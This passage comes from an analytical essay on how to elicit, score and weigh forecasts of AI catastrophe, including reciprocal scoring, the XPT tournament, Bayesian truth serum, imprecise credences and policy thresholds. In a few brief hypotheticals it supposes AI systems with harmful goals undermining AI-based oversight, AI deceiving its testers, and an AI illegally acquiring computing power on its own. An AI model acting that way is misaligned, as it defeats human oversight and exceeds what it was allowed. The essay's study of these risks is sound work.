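1. Recruit people with strong track records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Ask both groups the same question, and tell everyone that the prize depends on how close they come to the other group's median.
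3. Let the members of each group share evidence and arguments among themselves.
4. Collect the forecasts, calculate the medians and pay at once. The prize falls with the squared distance between a person's forecast and the other group's median.

If a forecaster knows only that the other group is careful and accurate, her best guess at its median is what careful and accurate people would conclude, so she has to work on the question herself. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer the stable Schelling point, meaning the choice people settle on when they have to match each other without talking.

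#### When honest effort pays

When forecasters are rewarded for matching each other's answers, inaccurate answers can be stable too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing only their own answer.

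Karger and colleagues rule out the two lazy equilibria by adding assumptions. They assume that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that everyone who works hard expects the other hard workers to reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, Bob and Charlie can win only by working hard.

The assumption that hard-working forecasters will reach the same answer is doubtful for AI catastrophe. The XPT's two groups were still far apart after months of argument. A forecaster who expects such disagreement has to predict what sort of people are in the other group, and she can't learn that by studying AI.

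In a more formal version, each forecaster gets a noisy measurement of the truth, which becomes more precise with effort. This version assumes the measurements are correct on average, so the best prediction of the other forecasts is also the best estimate of the truth. But reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that all the forecasters share. If every measurement were 5 percentage points too high, all the forecasts would rise together, so the distances between them and everyone's prizes would stay the same.

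#### The two tests

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that would resolve. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including temperatures, share prices and Covid cases. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on Brier scores, another competed for the same prizes by matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

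On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, at 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations better than the control group's average. A few very bad forecasts dragged that average down, so the median member of the control group was also 0.34 better than it. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group but still better than the control group. So asking people to predict a panel's forecasts can produce about as much accuracy as asking them to predict events, at least when the panel is known to be good and past data are plentiful.

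In the second test, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid that year, first with no sudden change of policy and then under each of 13 measures, such as a mask mandate. The difference between the two estimates was the measure's estimated effect. Nobody can ever observe most of these outcomes, because the government didn't adopt the measures in that form.

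The teams had no contact but ranked the measures in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought the most effective option was a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to save more than 40,000 lives. Later research supports parts of the ranking, including the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gives less support to the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters thought was the most effective single measure, but the order they considered was stricter than most that states imposed.

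The forecasts that assumed no policy change could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The United States recorded almost 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021. The median forecaster had given at most a 5% chance to a 2021 total that high. The estimated effects of the policies may have been more accurate than the totals, but the totals show how far wrong a panel can be when its members agree. The two teams were also reading the same epidemiological models and news, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looks.

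### Good predictors of others in the XPT

The XPT paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the second skill *intersubjective accuracy*, and found that participants who were better at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

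The result seems to suggest that the more skilled forecasters were less worried. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the result as a reason to favour the tournament's low estimates, since people who predict others well may also predict events well.

But the same pattern can arise without any skill. Suppose nine people who know nothing about AI or each other put the risk at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 25%, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with them. The median is 0.4%. The five people at or below the median are within 0.4 percentage points of it, while the other four miss by 0.6 to 24.6 points. The five best predictors are therefore the five least worried people, and their median estimate is 0.1%. Measuring the errors as ratios would remove most of this effect, so the finding is little evidence of skill unless it also holds on that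 scale.

The bonuses also did not secure everyone's effort. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and losing motivation as the tournament went on.

### Converging on a published number

The XPT's medians are now public, so participants in a similar tournament can easily use them to predict one another's forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that people will start from the published figure and adjust it slightly for recent news. Estimates would then converge without anyone having learned more about AI.

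A simple example, which is not in the essay, suggests that the pull could be strong. Suppose everyone has seen a published estimate of 0.4%, and a forecaster has her own equally reliable evidence pointing to 3%. Her honest forecast is halfway between them, at 1.7%. But the other group hasn't seen her evidence, so if its members report honestly, her best guess at their median is only 1.05%. If they are making the same calculation about her group, she should lower her forecast to about 0.7%, and each further round of this reasoning halves the remaining distance to 0.4%. If she and everyone else cared equally about the truth and the prize, she would report about 1.3%.

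The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this result because it assumes that forecasters start with no shared information. Real forecasters of AI risk have always had some. The XPT's background material on the subject listed seven earlier estimates and surveys, four of which gave 5%. The medians did not end up at 5%, so forecasters do not always converge on a published number.

Karger and colleagues accept that their method is "not knave-proof" and offer several defences. Forecasters who suspect the other group of bias have less reason to adjust for it if its members are known to be well calibrated. Someone with private information should still use it if the groups are large. If each of the other group's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Organisers can discourage laziness with prizes for good arguments and prevent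 collusion by keeping the groups anonymous.

These are reasonable precautions against cheating and laziness, but they do less to stop forecasters from relying on a respectable published number, which they can do without being lazy or biased. The 0.5% calculation also works better for an article that anyone might find than for a judgement that only a few people share. Karger and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen, who showed that paying people for matching answers elicits only what is common knowledge between them.

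After the Covid tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. All seven said one reason was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's median, even if it was inaccurate. The distortion was small, but it was towards a number they could see, as we would expect if the objection is right.

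### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a different method, called Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Predictions score higher the closer they are to the actual shares. Answers score higher if they are *surprisingly common*, meaning more common than the respondents predicted as a group.

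Suppose an organiser asks a group whether the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1%, and rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted and penalises those that are less common. Before considering their own opinions, everyone thinks it equally likely that 40% or 10% of the group would say "yes" if answering honestly. A person who believes the risk is above 1% treats her own opinion as evidence about the group's, and raises the probability of the 40% case from 50% to 80%. She now expects 34% of the group to agree with her, while people who disagree expect only 22%. If the real share is 40%, the average prediction is about 27%, so "yes" is rewarded. If it is 10%, the average prediction is about 23%, so "yes" is penalised. Since she thinks the 40% case is much more likely, she does best by saying "yes", even though she expects to be in the minority.

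Reciprocal scoring would reward a dissenting forecaster for predicting the majority's "no", so Prelec's method protects dissent better. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which it made people more honest in online surveys. But it requires that everyone start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and that people who share an opinion draw the same conclusion from it. Sceptics and worried people who mix with different groups may not meet these conditions.

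Even when the method works, it only reveals what people think. If everyone has absorbed the same mistaken argument, they will all report its conclusion honestly and be paid. Prelec and two colleagues later proposed choosing the surprisingly common answer as the one most likely to be correct, which would favour "yes" in the 40% case. This makes sense if the minority knows something that the majority doesn't, and knows that the majority doesn't know it. The dispute over AI risk is about whether the worried minority has such knowledge.

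### Indicators that resolve sooner

An organiser can look for questions that will resolve soon and whose answers should change the distant forecast, instead of scoring that forecast directly. The sceptics and worried people in the institute's adversarial collaboration found few questions that would bring their views closer together, but a question can still be useful to a forecaster even if it doesn't settle a disagreement.

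*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find earlier questions that are informative about a later one. Experts were asked to build a tree in which each branch is a possible answer to an earlier question and has its own probability for the final question. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus now invites the public to forecast that question, the four most informative earlier questions, and the risk given each answer to those four.

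To see how one can measure an indicator's value, take a forecaster who puts the risk at 3% and is considering two questions:

| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 20% | 1% |
| Risk if "yes" | 9% | 50% |
| Risk if "no" | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Expected gain, Brier score | 0.0009 | 0.0022 |
| Expected gain, log score | 0.0119 | 0.0112 |

In both columns, the two conditional risks average to 3% when weighted by the probability of each answer, as coherence requires. The expected gain is how much she expects her extinction forecast's score to improve once she knows the answer. The rare but dramatic indicator B is more than twice as informative as A under the Brier score but slightly less informative under the log score, so the choice of which indicator to watch can depend on the scoring rule.

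When an indicator resolves, only part of this table can be tested. If the answer to A is "yes", an organiser can score the forecaster's 20%. The 9% is still only a credence, but the organiser can check whether she moves to it. If she stays at 3%, either she had other news or she didn't mean what she said.

Choosing the indicators also depends on judgement. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using intersubjective scoring for this choice too, by testing how well people predict which questions others will find informative. This would show what a group considers relevant evidence, but its members could all be wrong about what is relevant.

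### When the format changes the answer

All these methods depend on people having a probability in mind to report, which is doubtful for very small probabilities. In the public survey that accompanied the XPT, switching the answer format from percentages to odds cut the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. That 750,000-fold difference is far larger than any gap between the XPT's groups.

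The example probabilities shown with the question could also have influenced people, so the units may not be the whole explanation. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries and other remote chances. One commenter suggested giving the percentage group very unlikely examples, such as death by lightning, and the odds group ordinary ones, such as the roll of a die. If the answers followed the examples, the units would explain less of the effect.

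The institute employee guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible because most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters were more fluent with probabilities. A commenter replied that even a weaker effect could be very large. If switching to odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 instead of 750,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 300,000.

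Some answers suggest that forecasters have trouble with probabilities near zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of the XPT forecasts on each of four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that most of these zeros came from superforecasters. A forecaster who enters zero may mean "impossible" or only "too small to bother with". The XPT did not pay people according to whether humanity survived, so these zeros are not evidence that anyone was exploiting the rule described above.

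Breaking the event into steps lets people work with more familiar numbers, but it creates a format effect of its own. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%, while six at 40% multiply to 0.4%. A forecaster who is unsure whether to put each step at 40% or 60% is therefore choosing between final answers that differ by a factor of about eleven. The institute's employee called forecasting low probabilities "very little studied" and said the institute had a project under way to remedy this.

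Reciprocal scoring does not prevent a question's format from affecting the answers. Members of the public would be rewarded for saying 5% if asked for a percentage and for saying 1 in 15 million if asked for odds, because in each case they would be correctly predicting the answers of people who had seen the same question.

### What a listener can take from each method

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, so similar forecasts from two separate groups show that the groups agree, but not that they are sincere. The similarity is evidence of effort only if the prize was worth working for and there was no easier way to predict the others. Bayesian truth serum supports sincerity if its assumptions hold, but someone who has never thought about the question can answer it sincerely. Of these methods, only early indicators check forecasts against what actually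 happens, and they can show that a forecaster was right about the indicator without showing that she was right about what it implies for extinction.

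## When the evidence does not fix one number

Some philosophers and risk analysts doubt that forecasters have a single probability of AI catastrophe to report. They think the evidence so far leaves a range of reasonable probabilities, and that a forecaster who picks one number from the range claims to know more than she does.

### Imprecise credences

An *imprecise credence* is a range, such as 50% to 70% for rain tomorrow. Formally, it is a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact probability to every event under discussion. The person who holds it considers one option better than another only if that option has a higher expected value under every function in the set. If the functions give different orderings, she can't rank the two.

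In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) illustrates this kind of ignorance with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Anywhere from none to all three of the hidden sides could have stars, so the chance of rolling a star could be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. To get a single credence, she has to guess how likely each hidden side is to have a star. If she guesses one-third, the proportion among the sides she has seen, her credence in rolling a star is 33%. If she guesses one-half, it is 42%. She can't tell from the sides she has seen which guess is better.

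Lohn proposes two measures to use alongside probability. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an event. Here it is 1/6, because one side definitely has a star. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the event. Here it is 4/6, because two sides definitely have no star. The gap of 3/6 between them is ignorance, and seeing all six sides would remove it. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, especially when sources conflict.

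An expert who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% could mean very different things in these terms. Lohn calculates the probability as the evidence for the event divided by all the evidence, for and against, and leaves ignorance out. His examples include these:

| Expert | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, sure of the evidence | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
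| Worried, mostly ignorant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |
| Sceptical, half ignorant | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The last two experts' probabilities of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 250, about as much as the two groups' did at the start of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Yet the two experts agree about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, and disagree only about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that the real groups agreed this much about the evidence, because the worried participants also cited evidence for catastrophe that the sceptics found weak.

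The mostly ignorant expert's 25% is also very sensitive to new evidence. If her evidence for catastrophe doubled to 0.1%, her probability would rise to 40%. The same addition would barely change the first expert's 25%.

Combining experts' opinions in this system can produce almost any answer. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief of 4.2%, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this range of answers an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts may be worse at estimating Belief than probability, because they have had less practice at it.

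His practical advice doesn't depend on any of these rules. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. The answers would at least help policymakers tell an expert who has studied good evidence from one who has hardly any.

### Unknown ways to survive

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, goes further and argues that nobody can give a number or a range. He relies on a distinction the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew between *risk*, where people know the odds, and *uncertainty*, where the odds are unknown or undefined.

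Grossi starts from a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which four things could save humanity. AI might never become extremely powerful, people might ban the research, powerful AI might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. Someone with no idea how likely these are might give each one a 50% chance of failing, assuming the earlier ones have failed. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

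The list may be incomplete. If Grossi adds a fifth item for "some other way to survive" and gives that a 50% chance of failing too, the probability halves to 3.125%. If she then finds that the fifth item contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, it falls to 0.39%, which by coincidence is almost exactly the XPT superforecasters' median. She can also raise the number. People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, which won't work if the AI has harmful goals. If half of all oversight methods rely on AI in this way, the chance that oversight fails rises to 75% and the total to 9.4%.

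This is a good argument against deriving a probability from pure ignorance, since the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, but it is weaker against people who have reasons for their inputs. Adding more ways to survive can only lower the product, so someone with good grounds for the first four probabilities would still have an upper limit. Grossi replies that the unknown parts may interact with the known ones. For instance, an attempted ban could cut off funding for safety research and leave people less able to control a powerful system built anyway. He concludes that a probability of catastrophe makes sense only under stated assumptions about what the model leaves out.

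### Do rival models predict the same history?

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that more evidence won't narrow the range of probabilities for AI catastrophe, even though it normally would. The essay calls a probability *canonical* if every reasonable scientific framework would give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a huge asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers agree on the mechanism, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree about the mechanism itself.

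Suppose there are two models of how AI will develop, a dangerous one that gives a 30% chance of catastrophe and a safe one that gives 0.1%. The essay imagines ideal reasoners who favour simple models, halving a model's starting credence for each extra binary digit it takes to write down. Which model is simpler depends on the reasoner's language, meaning the concepts the reasoner treats as basic. If the dangerous model is five digits shorter than the safe one in Ada's language and five digits longer in Ben's, Ada starts with odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the dangerous model and Ben with 32 to 1 against it. Weighting the two models by these odds, Ada puts the risk at 29% and Ben at 1%.

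New evidence multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one model divided by its probability under the other. The essay argues that both models predict the history of AI so far equally well. If so, the ratio is about 1, and the evidence barely changes Ada's and Ben's odds. Adding moderate models doesn't help if a change of language shifts weight between whole groups of alarming and reassuring models.

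The conclusion depends entirely on that ratio. Here is what happens to the two estimates if the evidence does favour one model:

| Total evidence so far | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 1% |
| Favours the dangerous model by 20 to 1 | 30% | 12% |
| Favours the dangerous model by 400 to 1 | 30% | 28% |
| Favours the safe model by 20 to 1 | 18.5% | 0.15% |
| Favours the safe model by 400 to 1 | 2.3% | 0.1% |

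Evidence could distinguish the two models without a catastrophe. If 17 independent observations were each only 1.2 times as likely under one model as under the other, together they would favor that model by a factor of more than 20. With 33 such observations, the factor would be about 400.

The models also probably don't predict the same history. An argument for catastrophe includes claims about how training shapes an AI system's goals, how companies respond to warnings and how quickly governments react, all of which people can observe today. If the dangerous model implies that more capable systems will deceive their testers more often, and the safe model implies the opposite, every new generation of systems is a test. Two models could both be consistent with everything observed so far and still have assigned it very different probabilities.

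The essay's answer is that the same event can move the two sides in opposite directions. Suppose an AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software. Ada may take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, while Ben takes it as a warning that will prompt governments to regulate. If Ada thinks the discovery is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, her estimate rises from 29% to 45%. If Ben thinks it is half as likely, his estimate falls from 1% to 0.5%.

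But Ben's reading also commits him to predicting that governments will regulate. If they do nothing for several years, he should become more worried. Opposite reactions can therefore prolong a disagreement for a while, but later evidence can still narrow it. The essay recommends that the two sides agree in advance on early warning signs, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power on its own, and on what each sign would mean.

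The adversarial collaboration looked for questions of this kind, and its results fall between the two positions. Some answers would have changed a typical worried participant's odds of catastrophe by a factor of about five and a typical sceptic's by about 3.5, so the participants thought the near future could be informative. But they considered such answers unlikely, and expected the answer to even a good question to close little of the gap. For the next few years, the evidence will therefore probably still allow a wide range of estimates, although some possible findings could narrow it.

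The essay also objects to vague definitions of the event. If a catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can confirm it, because people might recover later. Any rule used to decide by a fixed date whether the catastrophe has happened will therefore be wrong in some possible futures. This is a fair criticism of that definition, but the XPT's definition of extinction avoids the problem.

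### The case for a single number

Defenders of single numbers can accept that AI forecasts are shaky. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much a person knows. Someone should give heads a 50% chance with a fair coin, and also with a biased coin if she doesn't know which side it favours. Similarly, a person can answer "no" both to a question that scientists have studied for years and to an absurd one that nobody has studied. People can ask separately how much evidence supports the answer.

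On this view, refusing to give a number only makes the speaker harder to understand. If engineers say that a crewed Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely", a space agency can't tell whether they mean 5% or 25%, and the two may call for different plans. Words can also hide a large disagreement. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* replies that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a figure near 0.015%. Narayanan and Kapoor give the story as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. It is at least as good an example of people using the same word differently, because without the 15% nobody would have noticed how far Khan's idea of optimism was from theirs.

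Numbers also show how much people change their minds. If someone raises her forecast from 2% to 4% after an incident, others can see how much it mattered to her and check whether she reacts as strongly to good news. They can check much less if she only goes from "concerned" to "very concerned".

Someone who uses a range of probabilities can also miss a certain gain when betting. Suppose her credence in heads is the whole range from 20% to 80%, and she judges each bet by the probability in that range that is worst for her. She will refuse a bet that wins $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails, because at 20% she expects to lose $20. She will refuse the same bet on tails for the same reason. But taking both bets on the same toss would have earned her $20 however the coin landed. She can avoid this if she knows that both offers are coming, but people often don't know what choices they will face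 next.

Astral Codex Ten adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something after all. They do know that most technologies haven't destroyed anything. The 50% is less convincing, because it too depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Astral Codex Ten also cites research in which superforecasters' 23% was more accurate than a rounded 20%, but that research used questions that resolved, and a decimal place in a forecast of extinction may carry no information.

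The best argument for giving a single number is clarity, but a range can also be clear. "Between 0.4% and 3%" is far more informative than "unlikely".

### Why nobody can score a range like a number

A practical disadvantage of ranges is that no scoring rule encourages honest ranges the way the Brier score encourages honest single forecasts. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that any rule that never penalises an honest range, judged by every probability in that range, must give every report the same score. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues published a related result in 2012.

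The bowl-shaped curve behind the Brier score helps explain why. Its height is −0.25 at 50%, −0.24 at 60% and −0.21 at 70%. Suppose a forecaster's credence is the range from 50% to 70%. She has no reason to pretend to a precise belief only if reporting the range scores at least as well as reporting 50% when the probability is 50%, and at least as well as reporting 70% when it is 70%. The expected score of any fixed report follows a straight line as the probability changes. If that line reaches at least −0.25 at 50% and −0.21 at 70%, it reaches at least −0.23 at 60%, which is better than the −0.24 expected from reporting 60%. So someone who believes exactly 60% would do better by claiming to be unsure. The only way to remove both incentives to lie is to flatten the bowl into a straight line, but then no report scores better than any other.

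Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. She must turn the range into a decision, for example by taking its average or its worst case, and she pays the forecaster a share of what the decision earns her. If she announces one fixed method, he can still report a single number that leads to the same decision. She therefore announces a lottery over methods and draws one after he has reported.

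Suppose the scorer draws a point at random between the two ends of a forecaster's range and scores it as an ordinary forecast. A forecaster who believes the probability is between 50% and 70% then has a reason to report both ends correctly, since any point between them might be scored. If he claims to believe exactly 60%, his expected Brier score gets worse by 0.0033.

The proof assumes that the forecaster settles his own indecision by whichever method the decision-maker draws. It also assumes that any change in the probability would change her best decision, which is true of few real choices. The incentive to report the full range is tiny when the probabilities are small. A forecaster who reports only the midpoint of a range from 0.4% to 3% loses less than 0.0001, or under a cent on a $100 prize. Like the Brier score, this scoring rule can be applied only once the outcome is known, so it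 can't help with forecasts of extinction.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard than private investors, who can rely on any forecaster they like. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. It would burden the people and companies who benefit from open models, and officials couldn't justify that burden to them just by citing a forecaster's good record.

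Sometimes a track record is reason enough to trust a forecast. Few people who must evacuate before a hurricane could follow the meteorologists' calculations, but they can check how often past hurricane forecasts were right. That record supports trust because it covers the same kind of event. The demand for reasons is therefore strongest where the fourth step in the argument for trust is weakest, as it is for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that a forecaster's record on AI milestones can inform less drastic policies.

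They also place the burden of proof only on advocates of restrictions, who must justify their estimates, while the reasons forecasters might *under*estimate the risk are outside the essay's scope. But a government that declines to act also relies on an estimate, because inaction is reasonable only if the risk is low enough or the remedy bad enough. The essay's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is such a forecast. A commenter asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

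The asymmetry might still have a moral basis. Many people think a state needs a stronger reason to forbid something than to allow it. But companies that build powerful AI may endanger people without their consent, and those people can also demand reasons they could accept. Liberal principles alone don't determine whose demand comes first.

### Two decisions

How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government is considering two measures to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. It values each life at $1 million and ignores future generations. A safety-testing programme would cost $10 billion and remove a hundredth of the risk. A worldwide restriction on the most capable models would cost $10 trillion in lost output and remove a tenth of the risk. The dollar figures and risk reductions are invented.

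| | Testing | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 0.4% | $320 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 3% | $2.4 trillion | $24 trillion |
| Risk at which benefit equals cost | 0.0125% | 1.25% |

The testing programme is worth its cost whether the probability is 0.4% or 3%, so the government can approve it without deciding whether superforecasters or AI experts are closer to the truth. The restriction is worth its cost only at the higher probability.

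Preventing catastrophe justifies even a cheap measure only if the catastrophe is likely enough. If the risk were one in a million, the testing programme's expected benefit from preventing catastrophe would be only $80 million. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile "even if the risk is negligible", for example because the same tests also catch ordinary security flaws.

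The estimated effect of a measure can matter as much as the probability of catastrophe. If the restriction removed only a fortieth of the risk instead of a tenth, it would not be justified even at 3%. If it raised the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it would do more harm at a higher probability of catastrophe. A forecast of catastrophe doesn't estimate these effects. It may also include a guess about what governments will do. A forecaster might say 0.4% because she expects strict regulation, and her low number would then be no reason to reject regulation.

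A government that accepts the whole range from 0.4% to 3% should still fund the testing, since every probability in the range supports it. To decide on the restriction, it also needs a rule for acting on a range. If it acts on the worst case or on the midpoint of 1.7%, it will restrict. If it restricts people's freedom only when even the lowest reasonable estimate supports doing so, it won't. This last rule is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Choosing between these rules means deciding which mistake would be worse, and a forecaster's record doesn't help with that.

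Governments can put off the choice. The Cosmos Institute essay points out that they prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. It recommends funding several approaches, starting with cheap and reversible steps, and requiring observable milestones before committing more. A government could begin the testing now and announce which results would lead it to restrict the most capable models. It would still have to judge how alarming those results need to be, but forecasters could build a track record by predicting whether they will occur.
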